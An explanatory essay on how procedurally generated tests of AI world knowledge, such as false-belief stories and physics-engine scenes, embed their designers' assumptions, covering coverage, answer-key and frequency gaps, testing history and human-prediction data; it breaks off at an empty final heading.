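# Procedurally generated tests of human-like world knowledge, and the limits set by their designers' assumptions

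## What is a scenario generator, and why do evaluators use one?

A scenario generator is a computer program that produces test scenarios for AI systems, together with their correct answers. The scenarios are usually small and ordinary, such as a ball rolling behind a screen or someone putting away a pair of scissors. The program creates each one by filling in a story template or running a simulation, then works out the answer using a rule its designer wrote. Researchers use these programs to test whether an AI system understands the everyday world. Because the designer supplies both the scenarios and the marking rule, it is unclear whether a high score shows that the system understands the everyday world or that it agrees with the designer about it.

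Invented test material is common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing language models) from leading conferences. Of these, 40.7% used constructed tasks at least in part, such as questions about fictional conversations, while fewer than 10% used complete real-life tasks. The makers of 47.5% generated synthetic examples to enlarge the test. People write many constructed items by hand, so these figures give only a rough idea of how many tests come from programs.

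### What people expect of the world

*Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an agent's internal representation of an environment, including its rules, objects and causal relations. A human world model is the everyday expectations about objects, people and events that someone relies on when reaching for a cup or guessing why a friend is late.

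Intuitive physics, the part of world knowledge that concerns objects, consists of people's untaught expectations about how things move, touch, support one another and break. According to the infant research summarized in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), two-month-olds already expect objects to persist, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through each other. At around six months, they expect a liquid to pass through a barrier that would stop a solid. By their first birthday, they have gone through several stages in understanding inertia, support, containment and collisions.

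Folk psychology is people's everyday explanation of behaviour by beliefs, desires, feelings and character. If a colleague walks back to the office from the bus stop, an onlooker supposes that she has forgotten something and wants it. Such explanations depend on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people, including beliefs the onlooker knows to be false. The Sally–Anne task is a classic test of this ability. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and a child has to predict where Sally will look when she comes back. To answer "the basket", the child must distinguish where Sally believes the ball is from where it actually is.

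A chemistry examiner can draw questions from a syllabus, but nobody has one for the human world model, despite attempts to write down what people know. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to record common sense as formal statements. By 2002 it had cost 60 million dollars and taken 600 person-years of work, and by 2017 it held about 24.5 million statements, largely written by hand. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called it a "catastrophic failure", partly because it needed endless data. In *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge*, Ilievski, Oltramari and colleagues (2021) sorted the contents of existing collections into 13 dimensions, including time and desires or goals. They judged that earlier efforts to consolidate such sources had partly succeeded, with "no clear path towards a comprehensive solution".

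*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* gives an example that illustrates the problem with listing cues. One figure is moving towards a box and a second figure blocks the way. Infants and adults tend to read this as hindering, so someone writing a list might record that blocking another figure is bad. But if the first figure is a known villain, blocking may be good. If the box holds something harmful that the first figure doesn't know about, the second is protecting them. If the first figure knows about the harm and wants the box anyway, the second is being paternalistic. The example was meant to show that people probably reason from a model of goals and beliefs rather than from a list of cues. It also shows why such a list would keep growing.

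Human expectations also change as people use them. Ying and colleagues distinguish detailed knowledge of a particular setting, such as a mental map of New York, from general principles, such as how objects fall. Someone who moves to a new city still knows how objects fall but forms a new mental map. A list of expectations written at any one time would leave out those that people form later.

### The parts of a generator

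The designer of a generator has no syllabus to follow, so they have to decide what to include. They first choose the variables, which are the ways scenarios can differ, such as who is present or whether they see an event. Each variable gets a set of values and a sampling frequency, which is how often the program picks each value. The program then turns the chosen values into something a test-taker can read or watch. A text generator does this with a template, a fixed scenario frame with slots for names, objects and places, which are called fillers. Finally, the designer needs an answer key, the rule or simulation that determines which answer counts as correct. The variables, their frequencies and the answer key together make up the designer's model of the domain.

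A toy generator, invented for illustration, produces short stories about a moved object. In each story, one person puts an object in a container and then either leaves the room or stays and watches as a second person moves it to another container. The story ends with a question about where the first person will look for the object. One output might be: "Maya puts the scissors in the drawer. Maya leaves the room. Tom moves the scissors to the basket. Where will Maya look first for the scissors?" The program picks from lists of 50 names, 100 objects and 40 containers.

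| Variable | Possible values | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 50 | none |
| Second person | 49 | none |
| Object | 100 | none |
| First container | 40 | supplies a word |
| Second container | 39 | supplies a word |
| First person leaves or stays | 2 | decides between the two containers |

Multiplying the values gives 50 × 49 × 100 × 40 × 39 × 2 = 764,400,000 stories. A single rule gives the correct answer to all of them, which is the first container if the first person left and the second if they stayed. The stories therefore contain only two situations, each with about 382 million sets of fillers. Scores also depend on how often the generator produces each situation. If the first person leaves in 80% of stories, a system that always names the first container, whatever happens in the story, will score 80%, compared with 50% under an even split.

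Frontier language models now often pass short false-belief tests of this sort, as Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, and test designers have moved on to longer stories with more people. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) built a generator similar to the toy but larger, and used it to both train and test a small language model. Their program has 40 names, 20 objects, 12 containers and 16 rooms. For each story it picks four people, four objects, three containers and three rooms, plays out an opening in which the people enter rooms and put the objects away, and then adds twelve actions drawn from seven types. People come and go, move things, and tell each other things in private or aloud. A state tracker records where everything is, what each person believes,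 and what each person believes about the others' beliefs, and the program takes the correct answers from the tracker's final state.

The toy had a single choice between leaving and staying, but this program has several ways for a person to know or fail to know something. When someone puts an object in a container, a person outside the room secretly sees it 19.9% of the time, and a person inside the room misses it 11.1% of the time. The designers also set how often the program proposes each of the seven action types, but the frequencies in finished stories differ because the program discards any proposal that the story so far makes impossible. It proposes moving an object into a container most often, in 25.5% of proposals. Only 29% of these proposals are valid, usually because the person and the object are in different rooms, so such moves make up about 12% of the actions in finished stories.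 Of the 14,261 questions that the program produced, 29.8% concern a false belief and 76.2% concern what one person thinks about another's beliefs or knowledge, which is presumably a different mix from everyday life.

### Simulators and language models

For physical scenarios, designers usually replace the sentences with a physics engine, software that computes how bodies move and collide, as in video games. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023) surveys 16 tests of physical understanding. One of them, PHYRE, consists of two-dimensional puzzles in which the system under test places one or two red balls in a scene so that, once the simulation runs, two particular objects touch for at least three seconds. PHYRE has a one-ball tier and a two-ball tier, each with 25 templates, and the program makes 100 tasks from every template. The template fixes the goal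 and which objects appear, while details such as size and position vary from task to task. To score an attempt, the engine runs the scene with the balls in place. Any placement that brings about the contact counts as correct, so the test needs no stored answer.

Game engines allow more realistic scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) used Unreal Engine, a commercial video game engine, to make 1,416 short videos of possible and impossible events. The system under test judges whether each event could happen.

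A newer kind of generator keeps the template but has a language model fill it in with whole sentences. One example is the BigToM test, which Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues introduced in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023). They first drew a causal template, a diagram of causes and effects in which a person's perceptions shape their beliefs, and their beliefs and desires together shape their actions. Then they had OpenAI's GPT-4 write one sentence for each variable in the template. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. A program then combined the sentences in different ways, so that Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in another. Two hundred filled templates in 25 conditions each gave 5,000 test items. GPT-4 varied the settings and wording, but the researchers supplied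 the causal diagram and the rule for the correct answer.

### The case for generated tests

Evaluators use scenario generators largely because they produce new test items. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, which may include published tests and their answers. Evaluators call this problem contamination, and it is widespread. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit from the evaluation of GPT-3 that flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks. Even tests behind access controls can leak into training data, for instance when one model learns from another's output.

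A controlled experiment in *CoEval* (2026) measured how much memorising test questions raises a model's score. The experimenters trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, to memorise 200 public science questions, and compared it with OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o mini. The small model scored 1.00 on the memorised questions, above GPT-4o mini's 0.845, but on 100 fresh questions of the same kind it scored 0.74, below GPT-4o mini's 0.81. A copy of the small model without this training also did worse on the fresh questions, by about 0.10, so memorising explains only about 0.16 of the small model's 0.26 drop.

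A generator can produce new items after every model has finished training. *BeyondBench* (2025), a generated test of reasoning, calculates that the chance of one of its problems exactly matching one in a training corpus of practical size is below one in a thousand. The toy generator achieves a similar rate on a smaller scale. If a system had trained on a million of its stories, about one in 764 new draws would repeat one of them. The system might still have learned the rule behind the stories. *BeyondBench* counts that as genuine learning, which is reasonable for algorithms but more doubtful when the rule stands in for understanding people.

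Generators also make it easy to produce matched sets, whose items differ in only one respect, so that an evaluator can tell what made the difference. For example, two toy stories can have the same fillers but differ in whether Maya leaves or stays. If an evaluator gives credit only when both answers are right, a system that always names the first container scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 25% on average. Bordes and colleagues extended the idea by making their videos in sets of four. A silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in its way, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Changing course is possible only with the brick, and rolling straight on is possible only without it. Each set therefore has one possible and one impossible video for each brick condition and for each path, so a system can't tell whether a video is possible from the brick or the path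 alone. This blocks the simplest shortcuts, which are regularities in generated items that give away the answer without the ability under test. Gandhi and colleagues added a further control in which the event does not affect the milk. In this version, a musician starts playing while Noor makes the latte.

A generator also reduces the need for human judgement. For *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) had 2,046 people each rate 50 of 4,407 short statements, which gave about 23 ratings per statement. At the same rate, BigToM's 5,000 items would need about 115,000 ratings. A generator's answer key supplies the answers immediately and at almost no cost, but people still have to check them. Bordes and colleagues had three annotators judge every video, and the majority verdict matched the answer key for 96.44% of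 the main set and 92.44% of the videos held back for final testing. For BigToM, two of the researchers read through 100 templates with all their conditions, 2,500 items in total.

A generator can also produce many test items, which makes scores more precise. For a system that is right 80% of the time, the standard error of the score is about 4 percentage points on 100 items and 0.4 on 10,000. The added precision lets an evaluator compare two similar systems, or break a score down by condition, without mistaking noise for a finding. That precision applies only to the kinds of scenario that the generator produces.

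### Construct validity and coverage

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, and a test can give precise scores without it. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the papers in their review offered some evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark.

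Such evidence can count against a test. Yi and colleagues suspected that several theory-of-mind benchmarks mostly test whether a system can keep track of events. To find out, they wrote the rules of such stories in a formal planning language, with four types of thing (people, locations, objects and utterances), a record of who has seen or heard what, and seven actions (move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell). A language model translated each story into this notation, a conventional program worked out the state of the world after every step, and the model then answered the question using that record. On MMToM-QA, a benchmark of household stories, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 61.4% to 88.3%, compared with 82.5% for people. Most of the test's difficulty had come from keeping track of events, but reasoning about beliefs also mattered. The researchers inspected 40 of the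 remaining errors on this and a similar benchmark, and in 27 of them the model had reasoned incorrectly from a correct record.

Coverage is the share of the situations in a domain, weighted by how often people meet them, that a generator can express. If *p*(*s*) is the proportion of everyday cases that are of kind *s*, then coverage is the sum of *p*(*s*) over all the kinds the generator can produce. Suppose, with invented figures, that whether someone knows where a moved object has gone depends on whether they were present for the move in 60% of cases, on whether someone told them in 25%, and on whether they worked it out from clues in 15%. The toy generator can express only the first kind, so its coverage is 60%. Adding 50 names would raise its output from 764 million stories to about 3.1 billion without changing its coverage. Adding one variable, for whether someone tells the first person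 about the move, would only double the number of stories but would raise coverage to 85%.

Real generators can be tallied in the same way. By Melnik and colleagues' classification, 13 of the 16 physical tests involve collisions, three involve stacking and one involves draping. Only two fully include properties such as mass or charge that become apparent when objects interact. In the others, mass often correlates with size, so it can be inferred from a single image. The survey excludes fluid physics by design, although babies have expectations about liquids at six months. Estimating coverage from such a tally would also require weights based on how often people deal with spills, stacks and crumpled cloth in an ordinary week.

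## Why would a generator limit what a test can show?

The argument that a generator limits what a score can show has five premises.

1. A generator produces only the scenarios that its templates, variables and fillers can express, at frequencies that follow from its designer's choices.
2. The answer key alone determines which answers count as correct.
3. A system's score is therefore the rate at which its answers match the key, on those scenarios and at those frequencies.
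4. Everyday life contains situations that the generator cannot express and mixes the others in different proportions, and people answer some of the generated scenarios differently from the key.
5. The score gives no information about the size of these differences.

If all five premises hold, the score measures agreement with the designer's model, and interpreting it as agreement with people requires evidence from elsewhere. Premises 1 to 3 describe how such programs work. Premise 4 is an empirical claim that fits some generators better than others. For example, a program that sets long-division problems leaves out very little of long division. Premise 5 is more open to dispute, because a good theory of the ability under test might let an evaluator infer something about the missing situations from the ones included.

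Premise 4 contains three gaps. The coverage gap consists of situations that the generator cannot express. The toy generator, for example, cannot express Tom texting Maya afterwards about the scissors. The frequency gap consists of situations that the generator can express but produces too often or too rarely. The key gap consists of answers that are correct under the key but that most people would not give. Suppose the toy generator's lists include ice cream, a lunchbox and a freezer. Maya puts the ice cream in the lunchbox and leaves, and Tom moves it to the freezer. The correct answer under the key is the lunchbox, but many readers might choose the freezer, reasoning that Maya would expect anyone who found ice cream in a lunchbox to move it there.

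Evaluators can find a key gap by showing the items to people and comparing their answers with the key. To find a frequency gap, they need some record of how often each situation comes up in life, but they at least know which situations to look for. They can't find a coverage gap by examining the test, because it contains no items about the missing situations.

### How far a score can be from agreement with people

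A short calculation shows how much each gap can matter. It is an original illustration and does not come from a published source. It uses four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- *S* is the system's score, the share of generated items on which its answer matches the key.
- *e* is the share of generated items on which the key departs from the most common human answer.
- *d* is the total variation distance between the generator's frequencies and the real ones, within the situations that the generator can express. To find it, add up the absolute differences in frequency over all those situations and halve the total.
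- *c* is coverage, the share of everyday situations that the generator can express.

The quantity of interest is how often, across everyday situations, the system gives the most common human answer. On generated items, matching the key and matching people can come apart only where the key and people differ, which happens on a share *e* of the items. Agreement with people on those items therefore lies between *S* − *e* and *S* + *e*. Moving from the generator's frequencies to the real ones can raise or lower that figure by at most *d*. So within the covered part of everyday life, agreement with people lies within *e* + *d* of the score. In the remaining share, 1 − *c*, the system might always agree with people or never agree with them. Putting the two parts together gives

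*c* × (*S* − *e* − *d*) ≤ agreement with people ≤ *c* × (*S* + *e* + *d*) + (1 − *c*),

where *S* − *e* − *d* counts as 0 if it is negative and *S* + *e* + *d* counts as 1 if it is larger than 1.

If a system scores 0.95 on a generator with *e* = 0.05, *d* = 0.10 and *c* = 0.4, its agreement with people within the covered part is between 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 and 1. Across all everyday situations, its agreement could be anywhere from 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32 to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 = 1.

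The values for *e* and *d* are not extreme. A majority of the IntPhys 2 annotators disagreed with the key on about 4% to 8% of videos, depending on the set. In the toy generator, *d* would be 0.10 if the first person left in 50% of stories but in 60% of comparable cases in real life. The coverage value is a guess, and it has by far the largest effect in the table.

| Case | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
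|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 0.32 | 1 |
| The system scores 1 instead of 0.95 | 0.34 | 1 |
| The key and the frequencies are perfect (*e* = *d* = 0) | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Coverage is 0.9 instead of 0.4 | 0.72 | 1 |

These are worst cases. A system that does well on the covered situations is unlikely to fail all the others, so its true agreement will probably be well above the lower limit. But that judgement comes from background beliefs about how abilities are related, not from the score.

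Generating more items does not help much either. With 100 items, a score of 0.95 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.043, which reduces the lower limit from 0.32 to 0.30. With a million items, the margin is about 0.0004 and the lower limit is back at 0.32. The extra items remove nearly all the sampling error in *S*, but they don't change *e*, *d* or *c*, which are properties of the generator.

The key gap also distorts scores at the top of the scale. A system that always gave the most common human answer would score 1 − *e*, or 0.95 in the example, because it would lose marks wherever the key differs from that answer. A copy of the designer, which applied the key's rule to every story, would score 1 and rank above it. A third system that followed the key but erred at random on 5% of items would have the same score as the perfectly human-like system, although it would agree with people on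 only about 90% of the generated items.

### Item forms and universe-defined tests

People who write school tests met this problem decades before anyone tested language models. Foster and Palmer trace the history in *Randomly Parallel Tests*, though they openly favour the method, and Foster runs Caveon, a testing company that makes item generators. In 1955 the test theorist Frederic Lord defined randomly parallel tests, whose items are drawn at random from a common pool. In 1968 H. G. Osburn took this further with the "universe-defined" test, whose items come at random from a universe of all the items that a stated set of rules can produce. Osburn claimed that the score is an unbiased estimate of how the person would do on the whole universe, meaning that their average score over many such tests would approach the score they would get on all of it.

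Hively, Patterson and Page built tests of this kind in the same year for the Job Corps, a US federal programme that gave young people education and work experience. They sorted arithmetic into classes of problem and wrote an item form, a set of rules for generating problems, for each class. Each trainee's test contained one random problem from every item form, in random order. Part of the motive was that trainees had been skipping the lessons, taking the existing test, asking what they had got wrong and immediately taking it again. According to Foster and Palmer, the new tests were highly reliable, but there were concerns about how far the scores generalised to the domains, even though the rules of arithmetic are well known.

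An unbiased test score estimates performance only on the universe of problems that the test's rules define. Suppose an item form produces subtraction problems in which both numbers have two digits and the second is smaller than the first. There are 4,005 such problems, and 1,620 of them require borrowing. A pupil who can subtract but has never learned to borrow would get the other 2,385 right, or about 60%. If the designer had forgotten about borrowing and written a rule that never made a digit in the second number larger than the digit above it, the same pupil would score 100%. Both scores would be unbiased estimates, but for different universes of problems.

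If a generator of subtraction problems left out borrowing, any arithmetic teacher would notice. A designer who writes rules for stories about people has no agreed list of cases to check the rules against, so an equally large omission could easily go unnoticed.

In 1974, Hively correctly distinguished reliability from validity. *Investigating Alternative Approaches for Analyzing Item/Task Model Data* (Olsen, Olsen and Smith, 2010) summarises his position that reliability is the accuracy of an estimate within the domain the tester has defined, while validity is the generalisation from that domain to the larger universe of knowledge. In terms of the bound, reliability concerns the sampling error in *S*, and validity concerns everything else.

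The approach saw modest use. By 1977 Jason Millman had written 132 item programs to supply seven tests for a statistics course. He objected to choosing items by their difficulty, because this breaks the random draw that ties the score to the domain. Foster and Palmer think that testers largely forgot these ideas from the late 1970s onward, and they put much of the blame on the technology of the time. In 1963 Lee Cronbach and two colleagues had noted two objections to the model, namely that universes are usually vague and that in practice nobody samples from them at random. A modern generator avoids both problems, because its code defines a universe exactly and a random-number generator does the sampling.

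### A precise domain can still be the wrong one

Testers then argued about whether good sampling from a well-defined domain made a test valid. Many thought it did, or at least that it gave the test "content validity". Some held that content validity was enough to justify using a reading test, others that it was necessary but not sufficient, and others that it was not a kind of validity at all. In *The Meaning of Content Validity* (1983), Fitzpatrick found that the term was used for six different things and concluded that testers should drop it.

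Several of the distinctions Fitzpatrick proposed in its place apply directly to generators. Content representativeness is how well the items sample the domain the tester has defined. Domain clarity is how precisely someone can tell from the definition which items belong. Content relevance is whether that domain covers the important parts of what the test's user wants to know about. Fitzpatrick's example is a maths test that contains every important kind of problem from a course, which gives a teacher some justification for using it to judge how well students learned the material.

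A generator does about as well as any test could on representativeness and clarity of definition. Its items represent its domain because they are drawn from it at random. Its definition is clear because it is a working program, and running it again will produce an equivalent test. This is close to Fitzpatrick's ideal of a definition from which someone else could build a comparable test. Neither quality is evidence of content relevance. An evaluator who reports that a test contains 10,000 random draws from a fully specified space is describing only representativeness and clarity, but a reader could easily take the report as a reason to trust conclusions about people drawn from the test.

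Fitzpatrick dropped the term on the grounds that validity concerns what a score means, which a tester can't establish from the items alone, without studying how test-takers respond. In the founding paper on construct validity, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) had already written that content validation requires the tester to accept the universe of items as defining the thing to be measured. Where no universe seems entirely adequate as a definition, the tester has to investigate construct validity instead. Most people would accept the 4,005 problems as the definition of two-digit subtraction. But it is hard to imagine anyone accepting 764 million stories about moved objects as the definition of understanding other people, so the designer of such a test has to do the harder work of investigating construct validity.

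### Automatic item generation

Testers returned to generators when tests moved onto computers and needed more new items than human writers could supply. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (2025), a critical review from the University of Graz, reports that most projects now use item models, the field's name for templates. The variable parts of an item model are either radicals, which should affect how hard an item is, or incidentals, which are surface features that should not. In the toy generator, whether Maya leaves or stays is a plausible radical, and her name is an incidental.

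According to the review, the number of item models limits how many different items a generator can really produce. Across the applications it covers, that number ranges from 6 to about 60. Allowing for some variation within each model, the review puts the usual ceiling at about 180 distinct items, even if the program outputs thousands. Evidence from people who take a test twice fits this. Their scores normally rise by about 0.4 standard deviations when the second test repeats the old items, but by only about 0.22 when the items are new. If the new items differ only in surface features, the gain is often almost as large as with repeated items.

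The review also separates generators by where their radicals come from. In a weak-theory generator, experts choose the radicals from experience and intuition. Experts are not very good at this, and across the studies the review cites, the correlation between the difficulty they predicted and the difficulty test-takers experienced ranged from 0.10 or less to 0.80. In a strong-theory generator, the radicals come from a tested model of the mental steps involved in solving the item. In two research programmes of this sort, predicted and measured difficulty correlated at 0.70 to 0.90 and 0.89 to 0.96, mostly for tightly structured tasks such as number series, shape puzzles and mental rotation. For a set of listening-comprehension items that developers wrote with a language model, the chosen features explained only 29% of the variation in difficulty.

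These figures concern difficulty, and a designer could predict difficulty well while leaving out half the domain. Still, they roughly measure how well designers understand their own items, and they suggest that intuition alone is a poor guide even for professional test writers. Most templates for everyday scenarios probably rely on the designer's intuition or on a simple causal diagram like the one behind BigToM.

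One case in the review shows how researchers can discover a designer's assumption. Many intelligence tests use figural matrices, grids of shapes in which the test-taker works out the missing one. Two researchers suspected that some design features of these puzzles produced differences between men and women that were unrelated to reasoning. They compared several matrix tests with one another and with number series, which test the same ability in a different way. Some features raised the chance that an item would favour one gender, and the differences did not extend to inductive reasoning in general. More matrices from one generator could not have shown this, because every puzzle would have had the same features. The researchers needed a second kind of test and a large number of human answers.

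### Every test has a designer

The bound holds for any test with an answer key, whether a program generated the items or a person wrote them by hand, so a defender of generators can fairly ask why they deserve special suspicion.

The figures that Bean and colleagues collected on where benchmark items come from support this reply. Of the 445 benchmarks, 43.3% included items that their makers wrote by hand, 42.6% reused items from earlier benchmarks, 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing sources, and 31.2% included items from language models. Only about a third relied on a single source. The methods of selection were no more neutral. Some 12.3% took all their items from whatever data was easily available, and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined space of tasks, which is what a generator does by default, and 7.0% chose all their items that way.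 (When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, so the percentages are approximate.)

Borrowed test items carry the assumptions of their original designers. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Results on a benchmark that reuses these questions would not have predicted how well language models handled larger numbers, which they struggled with at the time.

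Hand-written lists also have gaps. McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, defends the idea that a psychological test samples a large domain of possible items, but concedes that writing items is nothing like drawing people at random from a population. McDonald conjectures that writers commonly produce their best items first, and that later ones are weaker, belong less clearly to the domain and begin to fall into clusters. The writer may also be unable to state the rule for what belongs. A generator's omissions are easier to find, since anyone with the code can read its variables and list what is missing. The designer can then add a variable, and every later test will include it.

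Hand-written tests also depend on their designers, but a generator repeats its designer's omissions in every item. Suppose any one designer has a 10% chance of thinking of a certain kind of situation, such as learning something from a half-overheard phone call. If 20 people write items independently, the chance that at least one of them includes it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If one person writes a generator, the chance is 10%, however many items it makes. Real item writers are less independent than this, because they share a culture and often the same instructions, so the advantage of using many writers is smaller in practice. Teams who build generators could get some of that advantage by asking many people for situations before they fix the variables.

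Designers also differ in how much of a test they supply themselves. A generator's designer usually supplies the situations, their frequencies and the answers. Someone who writes scenarios by hand but takes the answers from a large survey almost entirely avoids relying on their own assumptions about the answers, though the survey may contain errors. Someone who samples recorded events from ordinary life relies much less on their own assumptions about situations and frequencies, but still chooses which records to use.

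### Inference beyond the items

Another reply is that generators do leave things out, but that this doesn't matter much. Doctors detect an illness by looking for a sign that it reliably produces, without sampling the patient's whole life. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about an employer who gives applicants a test with blocks and cares only whether the score predicts something useful, not whether a worker can manipulate blocks. On this view, a test of theory of mind need not resemble everyday life. The Sally–Anne task became a standard test because of what it may reveal about a child's grasp of belief, and it would keep that role even if nobody ever moved a ball from a basket to a box outside a laboratory.

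Measurement theorists have long argued over this. *Reflective measurement models, behavior domains, and common causes* (2013) sets out two positions: that test items are a sample of behaviour from a common domain, and that they are effects of a common cause. The measurement theorist Borsboom defines validity by a causal relation between the attribute and the test scores. If a single ability produces the right answers both inside and outside the generator's range, low coverage does little harm.

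Cronbach and Meehl describe the evidence needed to support such a conclusion. They imagine a questionnaire, test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat after they are told that they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation alone would not show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. So they add that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly people think after painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. The case for X rests on the variety of this evidence, which adding more questions to X could not have provided.

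A designer of generated tests could build a similar case, but the evidence would have to come from outside the generator. If systems that did well on the toy stories also did well at predicting what people do in recorded conversations, and if a change to a system that damaged one ability also damaged the other, that would be good reason to think the stories test something general.

McDonald doubts that test makers rely on causal theories as often as they say. He argues that they choose new questions by shared meaning. Given two statements about feeling tense and being even-tempered, people see at once that "I feel capable of coping with most of my problems" is of the same kind and that "I really like most people I meet" is not. A theory that traced anxiety to activity in a particular part of the brain would not help test makers write the next question, because people cannot report that activity.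 Designers of everyday scenarios probably work similarly. Someone who adds a phone call to the toy generator does so because being told something seems similar to seeing it, and is unlikely to have a theory that predicts that any system able to handle one will handle the other.

Even a good theory about people may not carry over to machines. The strong-theory generators in the Graz review predict what human test-takers find hard, but quite different things may be hard for a language model. Bean and colleagues note that exams for humans seldom repeat a question in different words, whereas small changes of wording are known to affect language models. An examiner can assume that a pupil who understands a question will also understand a paraphrase of it, but someone evaluating a language model has to test that assumption.

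A further obstacle arises when the goal is a human-like system, because people's own judgments remain the standard. Other tests can become more reliable than the standard their makers first used to check them. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, people first trusted the thermometer because its readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold. It then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists eventually developed a theory of heat that explained why it worked, so nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. A physics engine might similarly become a better guide than intuition to where a ball will land, but no improvement in the theory of falling balls can replace people's answers when the question is where they *expect* it to land.

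A generated test can therefore measure more than agreement with its designer, since the designer's model may match people closely and independent evidence may show that success on its items goes with success elsewhere. But the score alone establishes only agreement with the designer's model, and any conclusion about people is only as strong as the outside evidence on the key, the frequencies and the missing situations. In the worked example, suppose experiments established that the system's agreement with people is at most 0.10 lower outside the generator's range than inside it. Agreement would then be at least 0.80 in the 40% of everyday situations the generator covers and at least 0.70 in the other 60%. This would raise the lower limit on overall agreement from 0.32 to 0.74 without any new items from the generator.

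## Do people expect what a physics engine computes?

A generator's answer key should be hardest to fault in physics, because a physics engine applies well-established laws and the designer doesn't have to guess the answer. But there will still be a key gap if people don't expect what the engine computes. One way to find out is to show people the start of a simulated scene and ask them what happens next.

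*Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021) did this with 1,200 short clips. The clips were made in ThreeDWorld, a simulator that runs on the Unity game engine, and showed eight types of scene: toppling dominoes, stacks that may collapse, colliding pairs of objects, containers that may hold other objects, falling objects, objects attached to one another, objects that roll or slide, and cloth draped over things. The question was always whether the red object would touch the yellow one before everything came to rest. Contact stood in for the outcome of interest, such as whether a tower fell or a bowl caught a ball. The scenes contained plain toy blocks so that nobody could answer from knowing, for example, that cups usually stand on tables.

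Each type had 150 test clips, half of which ended in contact, and 100 participants, who watched all of them. Participants first practised on ten clips with feedback. In each test clip, they saw the first frame for two seconds with the two objects flashing in colour, then 1.5 seconds of movement, and then answered yes or no without seeing the rest. The researchers excluded 112 of the 800 participants, mainly for poor answers on attention checks.

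People were right on 71% of the clips on average, where guessing would give 50%. (The supplement's figures for the eight types average slightly higher, at 75%.) They did best on rolling objects, at 88%, and worst on attached objects, at 64%. Every type included some clips on which people did reliably worse than chance, meaning that most people gave an answer that differed from the key. On 10% of the clips, at most a third of people were right; on 22%, between one and two thirds were; and on the remaining 68%, more than two thirds were.

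These figures put limits on *e*, the share of items on which the key differs from the most common human answer. The key differs from that answer on the hardest 10% of clips, matches it on the easiest 68%, and could do either on the remaining 22%. So *e* lies between 0.10 and 0.32, compared with 0.05 in the worked example. A system that always gave the most common human answer would score between 0.68 and 0.90 on Physion, and a system with a perfect score would predict at least a tenth of the clips differently from most people.

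### Why most people can be wrong about the same clip

Many of the clips that misled people showed objects on the brink of falling, or had an unlikely event after the part people saw. In others, one object hid another at an important moment. Bear and colleagues suggest that people may have correctly judged how most similar scenes would end, but that these clips ended unusually.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A ball rolls towards a thin post and will touch it if its path passes within 1 cm of the post's centre. In the simulator, the ball is heading straight for the centre, so the answer key marks contact as correct. Viewers can't see the path that precisely, and their estimates vary around the true path with a standard deviation of 2 cm. A viewer who imagines the ball's path once has a 38% chance of imagining contact. If they imagine it 21 times and go with the majority, the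 chance that they predict contact falls to about 14%. Most viewers who do this will get the clip wrong, even though their reasoning about motion is sound and a miss is the better prediction from what they can see.

An influential theory holds that people predict motion roughly as a physics engine does, by running an approximate simulation in their heads from uncertain estimates of where things are. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed it in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (2013). They asked people whether towers of blocks would fall, and ran a physics engine repeatedly on each tower with the blocks slightly out of place. These noisy runs matched people's judgments better than the exact physics did.

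Physion also tested three AI models that received the simulator's record of the scene instead of a video. The record gave the positions of the points that make up each object, including those on surfaces that a viewer couldn't see. The most accurate of these particle models, DPI, was about as accurate as people overall. But on the clips that most people got wrong, the particle models' predictions didn't correlate with people's. Uncertainty about the scene probably misled people, whereas the models had exact and complete information. The models also always gave a definite yes or no, while people were often divided. Bear and colleagues suggested that adding noise to the models would make them more human-like.

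Across all the models in the study, the more accurate ones still tended to make errors more like people's, although none matched people completely. An answer key generated by a physics engine can therefore help to distinguish a poor model of human prediction from a better one, even if it becomes misleading for the most accurate models.

### Errors that noise does not explain

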